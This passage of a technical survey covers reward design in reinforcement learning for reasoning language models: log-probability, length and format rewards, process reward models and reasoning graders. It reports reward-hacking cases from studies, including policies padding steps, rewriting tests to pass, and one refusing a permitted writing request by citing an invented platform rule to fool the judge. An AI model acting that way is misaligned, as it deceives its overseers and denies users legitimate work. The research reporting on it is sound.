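The three rewards are close on the first figure, with a gap of more than 2 points only in the Llama runs on DeepScaleR. Each result is an average over two runs. Sampling lowers the scores of the log-probability policies by 9 to 14 points and those of the others by much less.

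The difference comes from the logarithm: a fall in the reference answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the log-probability as much as a fall from 1 to 0.1, so the policy learns to leave some probability on every plausible answer. This makes its random samples worse but its confidence better calibrated to the reference. On MATH, the Llama model's perplexity (the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token) on the reference answers was 2.2 with the log-probability reward and 13.9 with the checked-answer reward.

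The probability reward stops working for long answers. If a model gives each of 200 tokens a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of about $6\times10^{-61}$. Raising each probability to 0.51 makes the answer 52 times as likely, but the reward is still practically zero. The log-probability rises by 4.0, which is a large enough change to train on.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues found this pattern on written proofs and on Alpaca, a set of general instructions with mostly long answers. The probability reward left the Llama model's predictions of reference proofs unchanged, at −1.29 per token. The log-probability reward improved them to −1.11, matching supervised learning without reasoning. The results matched because the reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including the formatting tokens, so the model was effectively answering directly.

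Hanna and Corrado's condition for selecting thinking predicts something like this. Before training, the model predicted the reference proof better straight after the question than after its own reasoning, so thinking did not help. To find out why the reasoning got shorter, Kwiatkowski and colleagues sampled 1,000 chains of reasoning for each of 100 problems. Among chains for the same proof problem, longer ones tended to give the reference a lower log-probability. When all the problems were pooled, length and log-probability had a slightly positive correlation, but training compares outputs only within a problem.

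They tried to protect the reasoning in several ways. A stronger KL penalty kept it long but made the predictions worse. So did a charge for reasoning shorter than a threshold $l_0$ (between 100 and 500 tokens):

$$R_l(z)=c\cdot\min(|z|-l_0,\,0),\qquad c>0.$$

This term rewards tokens regardless of their content. Before reinforcement learning began, the researchers also trained a model to write reference answers after samples of its own reasoning, to get it used to having reasoning before the answer. Its reasoning then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but its predictions were still only as good as those from supervised learning.

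Tang and colleagues eventually beat supervised learning on proofs, with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Their runs were about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate, so the collapse may result from training with limited compute rather than from the reward. Much of the improvement came from the supervised term, though. When they removed it from the 70-billion-parameter run, the model's predictions plateaued at a worse level. Neither group graded proofs that the models wrote, so the results show how well a model predicts someone else's proof, not whether it can write a correct proof itself.

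Predicting the reference answer can also differ from being right when answers are shorter. Tang and colleagues trained on about 22,000 mathematics problems, at least 40% of which had answers that their checking program could not verify. Training on checked answers alone raised accuracy but did not make the reference answers on test problems more likely, because the program accepts many equivalent expressions and the policy can produce any of them. The likelihood reward favours only the reference's own expression, so reasoning that sets up its notation and wording raises the reward, as does reasoning that finds the answer. Simply stating the answer at the end of the reasoning also raises the reward, however the model arrived at it.

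#### Rewarding the gain over not thinking

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, apply the idea to ordinary text during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions. The model reads the start of a document, writes a thought $c$, and then predicts the next token $x_t$. The reward is the improvement over a prediction made without the thought:

$$r(c)=\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t},c)-\log\bar p(x_t\mid x_{<t}).$$

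The baseline $\bar p$ is a running average of the model's own parameters. After each step it keeps 99.9% of its old value and takes 0.1% from the current model. Hatamizadeh and colleagues argue that the model would drift too far from a frozen baseline, while a baseline with no lag would shrink the reward towards zero and encourage degenerate strategies.

In the algorithm as published, however, the baseline cannot affect the update. All the thoughts sampled at one position share the same no-thought score, so it cancels when the advantage subtracts the group's average reward. The update then uses the log-probability reward again, applied only to the tokens of the thought. A thought that makes the prediction worse than not thinking still gets a positive advantage if the other thoughts in its group make it even worse.

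The method nonetheless produced better models than the control. Starting from the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained one copy with the thought reward and one with ordinary next-token prediction on the same billion tokens of text:

| Average score | Starting model | Ordinary pretraining | Thought reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 24.4 | 30.8 | 31.7 |
| Science and general knowledge | 34.5 | 32.0 | 39.7 |
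| All, before further training | 30.3 | 30.9 | 36.0 |
| All, after the same further training | 39.3 | 39.9 | 42.5 |

The mathematics gain over ordinary pretraining is under a point. Most of the lead comes from science and general knowledge, where the control fell below the starting model, so part of the lead is due to the control getting worse. The 2.6-point lead that remains after identical further training is better evidence. Writing thoughts takes much more computation per token of text, but the reported advantage persists against a control given 35 times as much data to equalise computation.

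Because the target is the next word, this reward reinforces thoughts that repeat relevant context or guess the coming phrase, as well as thoughts that work something out.

### Format and length

A format check usually looks for the markers around the reasoning and the answer. In their checked-answer runs, Kwiatkowski and colleagues gave 100 points for a right answer, 10 for a wrong answer that their program could extract, and 0 when it could not find an answer. Tang and colleagues subtracted 10 points for omitting the phrase that introduces the final answer, and found that smaller penalties made training less stable.

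A small format reward can have a larger effect than its size suggests. If none of the answers in a group is right, the rewards differ only by format, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the format reward. If one output in a group of five has the right markers and the others do not, it gets an advantage of +1.79, the same as a lone right answer, whether the format reward is 10 points or 0.01. Kwiatkowski and colleagues used an algorithm without this division, so format kept a tenth of the weight. In either case, the format reward checks only for the markers, so the text between them can be anything. Qi and colleagues' policy often filled its reasoning block with placeholder text and lost no reward for it.

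#### The length bias in GRPO

Length can also affect training when no part of the reward mentions it. In its original form, GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each output and then over the $G$ outputs in the group. DAPO instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group. Before any clipping, the weight on each token of output $o_i$, with advantage $A_i$, is

$$\text{GRPO: }\;\frac{A_i}{G\,|o_i|}\qquad\qquad\text{DAPO: }\;\frac{A_i}{\sum_j|o_j|}.$$

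A prompt might have two outputs, a right one with an advantage of +1 and a wrong one with an advantage of −1. One has 100 tokens and the other has 400.

| Loss and lengths | Each token of the right output | Each token of the wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, right 100, wrong 400 | +0.005 | −0.00125 |
| GRPO, right 400, wrong 100 | +0.00125 | −0.005 |
| DAPO, either case | +0.002 | −0.002 |

Under GRPO, if one output is four times as long as another, each of its tokens gets a quarter of the reinforcement when both are right and a quarter of the penalty when both are wrong. The loss therefore favours shorter outputs among right answers and longer ones among wrong answers. *RL in Name Only* (2025) argues that researchers often take growing outputs as a sign that a model is learning to reason, when the growth comes disproportionately from wrong answers. Wen and colleagues' theorem offers a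 different explanation for the growth, that long reasoning succeeds more often.

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that wrong outputs became much longer than right ones when the base version of Qwen3-1.7B was trained with GRPO's averaging. But models tend to write more on problems they get wrong, whatever loss they are trained with. In *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers to 100 grade-school problems were already a third longer than right ones before training. After 100 steps of GRPO, the wrong answers had grown from 281 tokens to 295, while the right ones had stayed at 212. The bias would produce a change in this direction, but the change and the sample are both small.

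Other evidence suggests that the bias has a modest effect on performance. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that right and wrong outputs usually contribute about equally to a GRPO update, which limits the bias. The bias is stronger in GSPO, a variant that clips whole outputs instead of single tokens. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) removed the bias, repeated a comparison of training on right and wrong outputs, and found the same trends in performance. Tang and colleagues also saw no significant difference when they divided by length. The bias does follow from the arithmetic of the update and is easy to remove, but these results give little reason to think that it causes large increases in length on its own.

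#### Paying for shorter reasoning

A limit on output length already acts as a crude penalty. An output that reaches the limit before answering counts as a failure, so in a group with successes all its tokens, including any sound steps, get a negative advantage. Cai and colleagues excluded such outputs from the update, which avoids penalizing the sound steps but also removes the pressure to finish in time. A gentler option is to reduce the reward by an amount such as $\lambda\max(0,|o|-L)$, which grows with the number of tokens beyond a threshold $L$. Any such penalty rewards stopping earlier, and the easiest way to do that on a hard problem is to guess.

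Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *InftyThink+*, tried to avoid this by giving an efficiency bonus only to right answers. Their model reasons in up to five rounds and writes a summary at the end of each for use in the next. For an output with $n$ rounds, the reward is

$$R=\mathbb{1}[\text{right answer}]\times\left(1-\Big(\frac{n-1}{5}\Big)^2\right).$$

A correct answer earns a reward of 1 after one round, 0.96 after two, and 0.36 after five. A wrong answer earns nothing, however short it is. Yan and colleagues say this keeps the model from learning to give up accuracy to stop early.

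It does not quite do that. If the model is right 90% of the time after five rounds, the average reward for using all five is $0.9\times0.36=0.32$, so answering after one round gives a higher average reward once it is right 33% of the time. Dividing by the standard deviation adds to the pressure to use fewer rounds. When all five outputs in a group are right, but one takes two rounds and the others take one, the slower output gets an advantage of −1.79, the same as if it were the only wrong answer in the group.

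In the experiment, the efficiency bonus reduced both accuracy and output length. The 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 54.0% on four benchmarks with the correctness reward alone and 50.6% with the bonus, while its outputs shrank from about 20,000 tokens to 10,700. On the 2024 AIME problems, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 44.0%. The bonus therefore removed some text the model needed to answer correctly, as well as redundant text. Still, the model's average remained well above the 44.1% it scored before reinforcement learning, and many users may accept a loss of 3.4 points to halve the output length.

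### Scoring individual steps

*Process supervision* scores the reasoning steps, either along with the answer or instead of it. In the earlier arithmetic example, a grader that reads the steps could give a low score to the false statement that 17 × 4 is 78.

Two early comparisons made the case for feedback on reasoning steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) found that feedback on answers alone gave similar final accuracy on grade-school problems with less labelling, but that getting the steps right required feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated it. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) found that, on harder problems, a reward model trained on labelled steps was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained on outcomes. That study used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions.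 Using it as a reward in training is a harder test, because the policy then learns to write whatever scores well.

#### How the scores add up

A *process reward model* gives each step a score $r_t$ based on the question and the steps so far. Training needs one number or a series of advantages, and the rule for combining the scores strongly affects which solutions are rewarded. Suppose a failed solution has four steps with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. The average is 0.6 and the minimum is 0.3. Adding six trivial but true steps that score 0.9 raises the average to 0.78 without fixing anything. Deleting everything after the first step raises the minimum to 0.9. The minimum also penalizes a model that makes a mistake and then corrects it, since the low score for the mistake remains.

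*ScalePRM* (2025) documents both kinds of exploitation in policies trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When the average step score made up 40% of the reward and a verdict on the whole solution made up 60%, the number of steps rose steadily with the reward. Another published method of combining the scores, used without a step penalty, led the policy to put its whole solution into a single step. In a third case, the policy failed to solve the given problem, then appended a different problem with a correct solution. The reward model scored the whole text and gave it full marks. Format requirements prevented this last exploit.

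Padding earns nothing if each step is rewarded by how much it changes the true chance of eventual success. If $V_t$ is this chance after step $t$, the step earns $V_t-V_{t-1}$. A step that leaves this chance unchanged therefore earns zero, and the rewards add up to the last value minus the first, however many steps lie between. In practice, the true chances are unknown, and a learned estimate can have errors that the policy will learn to exploit.

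#### Training on step scores alone

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (*Reward Under Attack*, 2026) tested what happens when step scores are the only reward. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 2024 AIME problems against two public process reward models. The Skywork model estimates the chance of success at each step, and the reward was its score for the last step. The Qwen model is designed to detect the first mistake, and the reward was its lowest step score.

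With the Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to stop after one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no mistake, so the lowest score in the response is perfect.

To find out what the Skywork model was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues had the trained policy attempt the 2025 AIME problems, then reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 for the original policy's solutions, 0.641 for the trained policy's and 0.472 for the reworded ones. Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, which they attribute to style. Accuracy stayed near zero, so the other 57% may come from content that merely resembles progress, such as more elaborate steps, rather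 than from better mathematics.

The test was severe because a model of this size can hardly solve AIME problems, so training had few good solutions to reinforce. A policy that often succeeds might have less to gain from exploiting the scores. The test does show, however, that tests on fixed text are a poor guide to safety under training. When the researchers searched directly for strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions, a 100-token string raised the small Skywork model's average score from 0.31 to 0.92 on new problems, while the search failed completely against the Qwen model. Yet under reinforcement learning, the policy learned to exploit the Qwen model faster than the Skywork model.

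#### Combining step scores with the outcome

Most practical schemes keep a reward for the final result and add the step scores to it with a weight $\lambda$:

$$R=R_{\text{outcome}}+\lambda R_{\text{process}}.$$

The outcome term rules out an empty solution as the best policy, but training can still raise one reward while lowering the other. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes this in a model trained to judge responses, which received a process reward for critiques that resembled those of human reviewers. At first the reward counted how many of the human points the model covered, and the model wrote too many critiques. A measure that also penalised irrelevant points worked for longer, but late in training the model began to repeat identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The researchers then told the grader to check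 for repetition first.

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) found a similar split in an agent that edits videos by calling software tools. With a fixed $\lambda$, the process reward kept rising after the 30th update while the outcome reward declined. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. These habits may have helped early in training, but later they used up its action budget.

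The researchers prevented the decline by reducing $\lambda$ to zero between updates 20 and 30, so that the step scores guided only the early part of training. The agent also reasoned at greater length and reflected more often than with the fixed weight. However, it averaged 0.568 on three types of task, compared with 0.559 for training on outcomes alone, and this small lead is little evidence that better credit for individual steps made it better at the task.

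## Experiments with graders that reason before scoring

A grader can also be a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Developers often train such a grader only on whether its verdict was right, so a response-only reward shapes its reasoning just as it shapes a reasoning policy's. Another question, a practical one, is whether training with a grader that judges more accurately after reasoning produces better policies.

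### Three kinds of grader

Most of the chat results above used a scalar reward model, which scores one response at a time. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) describes two alternatives that produce text. Both read the prompt $x$ and two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, then write a token $I$ that names the better one. An *answer-only grader* writes $I$ immediately, and supervised training minimises $-\log v(I\mid x,y_1,y_2)$, where $v$ is the grader and $I$ is the choice in the preference data. A *reasoning grader* first samples an analysis $z$ from $v(z\mid x,y_1,y_2)$ and then a verdict from $v(I\mid x,y_1,y_2,z)$.

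DPO can directly use a grader's judgment of which of two responses is better. GRPO needs a number for each response, so the grader either scores each one separately or compares every pair in the group, with each response rewarded by the share of its comparisons that it wins. For a group of eight, the first method takes eight scores and the second takes 28 comparisons.

Mahan and colleagues tested the three kinds on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Before training, reasoning before answering raised the model's agreement with the labels in UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, from 52% to 68%. After training, the scalar model, the answer-only grader and the best reasoning grader all reached about 73% to 74%, so reasoning no longer gave an advantage on pairs similar to the training data. Mahan and colleagues report that generative graders did much better than the scalar model on pairs unlike the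 training data.

### Training a grader on its verdicts

The simplest way to train a reasoning grader is to sample analyses, keep those that end in the right verdict, and have the grader imitate them. In Mahan and colleagues' test, agreement stayed at 67% with this method, but adding the failures as rejected examples in DPO raised it to 74%. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* reports a similar contrast for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that compared short stories. Imitating successes raised its accuracy only from 60.0% to 60.7%, while GRPO, which also learns from wrong verdicts, raised it to 83.2%.

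With GRPO, an analysis receives a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. The grader is therefore a reasoning policy whose prompt contains two responses and whose final output is a choice between them.

Having only two possible verdicts weakens the pressure towards sound reasoning. In Wen and colleagues' theorem, that pressure is proportional to $q_1-q_0$, the difference between the success rates of sound and unsound reasoning. Flawed working seldom gives the right answer to a mathematics problem, but a random choice between two responses is right half the time, and a habit such as favouring tidy formatting may be right far more often. If careful analysis picks the preferred response 85% of the time and the formatting habit does so 75% of the time, the difference is only 10 points.

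The starting model also matters. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning failed to produce a reasoning grader from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct but succeeded with a related 49-billion-parameter model that already reasoned before answering. This fits Hanna and Corrado's condition that training favours thinking only if thinking already helps, though the two models also differ in other ways.

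### Accuracy on benchmarks

Reasoning graders do not consistently outperform scalar models on accuracy benchmarks. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, scalar models scored higher than generative graders at 7 and 8 billion parameters. Generative graders improved substantially as their size increased to 32 billion, while scalar models gained little even at 70 billion.

*From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces the thinking-supervised reward model, a grader whose reasoning is directly supervised. It grades answers to search queries sentence by sentence. For each sentence, it first judges whether the retrieved documents support the claim, then reasons about whether the documents can be trusted on that point, and finally judges whether the sentence is true. For example, a document might give 1949 as the publication date of *1984*, and an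 answer might wrongly give 1949 as the year Orwell wrote it. Human annotators supplied the labels and a short rationale for each judgement.

The graders were compared on F1, which combines the share of false sentences a grader finds with the share of sentences it flags that are actually false. A grader trained on whole answers scored 0.256, one trained on sentence labels 0.319, and one that also judged document support 0.324. The full model, which added a reasoning step, scored 0.338, a gain of 0.014. Further training with reinforcement learning made the grader worse than supervised training alone when the reward covered only correct final labels. It improved the grader only when the reward also covered the judgement of document support and gave extra weight to finding errors. The extra weight was needed because 87% of the sentences were true.

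Ma and colleagues then used the thinking-supervised grader to train a 32-billion-parameter policy. On 100 questions from a public dataset, the number of answers without a false sentence rose from 66 to 84. Training with a general preference model instead raised it to 76, and training with both graders raised it to 86. On 94 harder queries, the number rose only from 48 to 50 with the thinking-supervised grader alone, and to 59 with both. The grader can therefore be useful in training, especially alongside another, but it is unclear how much its reasoning contributed, because the comparison included no policy trained with the version that lacked the reasoning step.

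### Answer-only and reasoning graders in the training loop

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* directly compares graders that reason before scoring with graders that only answer, using creative writing. The researchers first trained a *gold judge*, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that answers without reasoning, to pick which of two stories posted on Reddit had more votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs. The gold judge then labelled about 21,800 other pairs of human-written stories, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller Qwen3 graders with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the answer-only graders with supervised learning and the reasoning graders with GRPO. At every size, the reasoning grader matched the gold judge's labels more often than the answer-only grader did.

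The policies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, run with reasoning mode off. At each step a policy wrote two stories per prompt, the grader compared them in both orders, and DPO updated the policy on the pairs where the verdicts did not cancel out. Training lasted about 460 steps. Every ten steps the researchers saved a set of stories, which the gold judge compared with stories from other points in training and from other runs.

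They converted the gold judge's choices into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. The chance that version $i$ beats version $j$ depends on the difference between their ratings:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j)/400}}.$$

The table gives the difference in peak rating between two policies of the same size whose graders were also the same size. A positive number means that the policy with the answer-only grader had the higher peak rating. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of comparisons.

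| Policy size | Grader size | Difference at peak | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | +269 | 128 to 488 |
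| 8 billion | 4 billion | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The answer-only grader gave the higher peak in seven of the eight settings. Its average lead across all eight was 126 points, which corresponds to winning 67% of comparisons. Five of the intervals exclude zero. The intervals cover only the uncertainty from resampling the recorded comparisons, so the result of a second training run could fall outside them.

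Policies trained with answer-only graders also fell less from their peak ratings by the end of training, losing an average of 60 points, against 130 with reasoning graders. In one run, the policy clearly exploited its reasoning grader. Its rating from that grader rose by 163 points between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell by 301. The averages are less certain because ratings can change a lot between neighbouring checkpoints. In the same run, the gold rating fell from 577 at step 450 to 501 at step 460.

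Larger policies seemed to exploit the faults of a reasoning grader sooner. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning grader, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, and the two smaller policies near the end of training.

The comparison does not establish that reasoning itself makes a grader worse for training, because the two kinds of grader were also trained differently. Supervised training shows the grader the right verdict for every pair, while GRPO only reinforces or discourages verdicts that the grader samples. The comparison did not include an answer-only grader trained with GRPO, which would have helped separate the two factors.

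The gold judge is another weakness. It answers without reasoning, comes from the same model family as the graders and produced their training labels, so its preferences may be closer to those of the answer-only graders. In a small check, a different judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, preferred the story from the answer-only run in 42 of 80 comparisons, close to an even split. The gold judge could also give high ratings to poor writing, since the run in which 94% of outputs began with the same line had an answer-only grader.

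### The opposite ranking under another gold judge

The ranking reversed in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons before scoring a response from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 graders on the judge's scores, then used the graders in GRPO to train three chat models that answered directly. Most of the reasoning graders first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then received a reward for giving scores close to the judge's.

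All the policies eventually earned nearly full marks from the graders that trained them, but their gold scores differed:

| Grader | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, answer-only | 87.8 | low |
| 14 billion, answer-only, with marking criteria | 89.7 | low |
| 8 billion, reasoning, GRPO only | 86.0 | low |
| 4 billion, reasoning, imitation then GRPO | 85.9 | high |
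| 8 billion, reasoning, imitation then GRPO | 89.3 | high |

The most accurate grader in the table trained policies with low gold scores, and the least accurate trained policies with high ones. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, scaled so that 100 is perfect. The gold judge wrote the marking criteria for each prompt.

The Llama-3.1-8B policy earned its high scores by tricking the judge, not by writing better answers. When a user asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success, it refused, citing a platform rule. It then wrote a fake end-of-response marker, praised its own refusal, and invented a policy that forbade exactly this request. Liu and colleagues found the same strategy in more than 100 outputs they inspected. The strategy also fooled GPT-4.1, the judge they used for the Arena-Hard benchmark, where the policy scored 89.6% in creative writing. Rewriting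 the gold judge's instructions to warn against the trick did not stop it.

The reasoning graders did not prevent reward hacking. The policies trained with them found text that both the grader and the gold judge scored too highly. A grader that has copied the gold judge's reasoning may also have copied its errors, so text that exploits those errors would get high scores from both.

This helps to reconcile the two studies. In each, the graders that did best resembled the gold judge. Answer-only graders did best under an answer-only judge, and graders trained to imitate the judge's reasoning did best under a reasoning judge. Reasoning graders trained with GRPO alone did badly in both studies. Neither ranking is therefore much evidence of which kind of grader would produce writing that people prefer.

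More reasoning helped under this gold judge. Graders trained on its brief analyses wrote about 43 tokens and had an agreement of 79.9, while those trained on its longest analyses wrote about 980 tokens and reached 89.3. Policies trained with the brief graders showed more severe reward hacking. Liu and colleagues used as many processors to run the reasoning graders as to train the policies.

### Why accuracy on fixed pairs can mislead

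An accuracy benchmark uses responses collected in advance, whereas during training the policy generates new ones and shifts towards whatever the grader rewards. Hardly any benchmark pair contains an invented usage policy, so a grader that wrongly favours such text loses almost no accuracy. Once the policy happens to produce such text in training, the reward makes it more common, and eventually most of the pairs the grader scores may contain it.

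The kind of mistake a grader makes matters as well as the number. Suppose two graders each choose wrongly on 20% of pairs, so a benchmark scores both at 80%. The first makes its mistakes at random. At the start of DPO, when the policy still equals the reference, a wrong label produces exactly the opposite update to a right one, so the average update is $0.8-0.2=0.6$ times the correct one. Training is slower but goes in the right direction. The second grader is wrong whenever the worse response is much longer, so its mistakes all favour length and the policy learns to write longer responses.

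Graders can also change which pairs the policy learns from. The creative-writing experiments excluded pairs from training if the grader gave opposite verdicts when the order of the two responses was swapped, so two equally accurate graders could produce quite different training sets.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* gives an example of a more accurate grader producing a worse policy. The study saved a reasoning grader at several points in its training and used each version to train policies. The gold judge rated the policy trained with the 79.2% accurate version higher than the one trained with a later version that was 82.3% accurate.

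### Rewarding the grader's reasons

A grader's reasoning may reveal problems that its accuracy does not show. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reasoning graders, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. Training an 8-billion-parameter policy with Qwen3-14B improved its performance, while training the same policy with RRM-32B made its performance collapse, though the reward rose steadily in both runs. On HelpSteer3, 40% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts rested on reasons that did not match a reference explanation, compared with 59% for RRM-32B.

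Lai and colleagues then trained graders with two rewards. One was given for a correct verdict, and the other only if the reasons also matched the reference. The first two columns of figures are for HelpSteer3, and the last is the policy's average over eight benchmarks, which was 53.9 before training.

| Grader | Right verdicts | Share of these with wrong reasons | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|
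| 8 billion, no further training | 72.9% | 45.8% | 58.1 |
| 8 billion, verdict reward | 72.9% | 44.6% | 57.6 |
| 8 billion, verdict and reasons | 73.1% | 34.6% | 59.7 |
| 14 billion, no further training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| 14 billion, verdict reward | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| 14 billion, verdict and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

The verdict reward increased the share of wrong reasons in five of the six combinations of two graders and three benchmarks. It also did little to improve the policies. Rewarding the reasons as well gave better policies at both sizes. With the larger grader, part of the improvement over the verdict reward was on mathematics and science questions with known answers. However, Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model, wrote the reference explanations, which gave the graders trained on them extra information about each pair. The benefit may therefore come partly from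 learning from that model.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used reasons from human annotators instead. One example asks for advertisements of at most 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the right response, but o3 checked the lengths, while o3-mini credited the response for a heading that claimed the advertisements were within the limit. A policy trained with a grader like o3-mini could earn the reward by adding such a heading, even if its advertisements were too long.

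Wang and colleagues multiplied the verdict reward by a score for how well the grader's reasons matched human ones. Their grader reached 87.1% on RM-Bench and 82.0% on JudgeBench, two accuracy benchmarks, 3 and 7 points higher than a grader trained on verdicts alone. An 8-billion-parameter scalar model listed in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) scores 82.6% and 73.4% on the same benchmarks, though the graders differ in more than their use of reasoning. Policies trained with the new grader gained 7% in creative writing on Arena-Hard. Human readers need to confirm this gain, because Liu and colleagues' refusing policy scored almost 90% on the same part of that benchmark.

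## Experiments on reward hacking with and without reasoning

A policy that reasons before answering can exploit a flaw in a response-only reward sooner than one that answers directly, but there is only weak evidence that it ends up exploiting the flaw more. In theory, at the optimum under a KL penalty, a bonus for some feature of the response multiplies the odds of that feature by the same factor whether or not the policy reasons first, so any difference must come from the starting models or from the path that training takes.

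### A planted flaw

Bhaskar and colleagues tested this by putting a deliberate error in the reward. They repeated their reinforcement learning on the two warm-started versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one that reasons and one that answers directly. Whenever a response contained the word "absolutely", they added 6.81 points, half a standard deviation, to the reward model's score. They then tracked the share of outputs that contained the word:

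| Training step | Direct policy | Reasoning policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

At step 70, the reasoning policy used the word in almost all of its outputs, and the direct policy used it in about a fifth. A developer who stopped training then would have seen a large gap, but it had disappeared by step 100. The direct policy's figures at steps 70 and 100 are close to the reasoning policy's at steps 40 and 70, so it seems to have followed much the same path about 30 steps later. The study's normal runs last 120 steps, which is long enough for both policies to exploit this flaw fully.

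The experiment shows that reasoning can accompany faster exploitation, but not how often it does, because there was only one run of each kind. The timing could easily vary between repeats, since a rare word spreads from a handful of early samples and chance has a large effect at that stage. The policies' different warm starts may also have affected the result.

The choice of word matters too, because "absolutely" fits into almost any chat response and hardly affects its quality. To exploit other flaws, the policy must take several coordinated steps, such as finding a test file and then changing it, or ignore the user's request. Reasoning might make more or less difference in those cases.

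### Habits that nobody planted

Bhaskar and colleagues also looked for habits that people often complain about in chatbots, including engagement-bait closers and self-praise. They compared the same two kinds of policy before and after GRPO with the ordinary reward, using the prompts from AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench. An engagement-bait closer is a final line that invites another message, such as an offer to explain more ways of doing something. Self-praise includes calling the response comprehensive or thorough.

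| Change during training | Direct policy | Reasoning policy |
|---|---|---|
| Words per response | +166 | +170 |
| Bullet points per response | +6.8 | +3.1 |
| Responses with an engagement-bait closer | +17.6 points | +23.2 points |
| Responses with self-praise | +11.4 points | +21.7 points |

Length grew equally for both policies. The direct policy added more than twice as many bullet points as the reasoning policy, which added more closers and nearly twice as much self-praise. The two benchmarks have 1,829 prompts in total, so the standard error of the differences in closers and self-praise is no more than about 2.3 points. The choice of prompts therefore doesn't explain the gap in self-praise, though a second training run might produce a different gap.

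It is less clear whether these habits are reward hacking. The study did not measure how much each habit raises the reward model's score, and some users like bullet points. In the small blind test described earlier, people more often preferred this reasoning policy's responses, even with the self-praise. The table is better evidence that the two policies drift towards different styles than that one exploits the reward model more.

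### Planning or discovery

One explanation for the faster exploitation is that a policy can use its reasoning to plan a response before writing it, and training can reinforce plans that lead to high scores. The other is that reasoning may make a policy's outputs more varied, so that it finds the flaw sooner and training can begin to reinforce exploiting it.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows how strongly early discovery of a hack can affect the outcome. The task gives the model two files, one with an arithmetic puzzle and one with the code that tests the solution. The reward depends on whether the tests pass, so the model can earn it by solving the puzzle or by rewriting the tests. The researchers fine-tuned three 3-billion-parameter models on 2,000 worked examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% contained a hack, and then trained them with GRPO.

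In all three models, hacking started latest with the 5% mixture, but whether the difference lasted until the end of training depended on the model. For Llama-3.2-3B, the mixture affected only how fast hacking developed, and every version ended up hacking about 80% of the time. For Qwen2.5-3B, the 5% version levelled off at about 19%, while the others reached roughly 45% to 52%.

The planted-word experiment does not fit the simplest version of this account. With 64 prompts per step and eight outputs per prompt, a 3% share puts the word in about 14 groups per step if it appears independently, and a 1% share puts it in about 5. The direct policy thus had more early examples to learn from. Suppose one parameter, the log-odds of the word, controls how often a policy uses it. If the share is $p$ and the bonus is $b$, the average push on that parameter per sample, before any division by the standard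 deviation, is

$$p\,b(1-p)^2+(1-p)\,b\,p^2=b\,p(1-p).$$

This is about three times as large at 3% as at 1%, so the direct policy should have moved first. But it did not move in the first 40 steps, when measured to the nearest percentage point.

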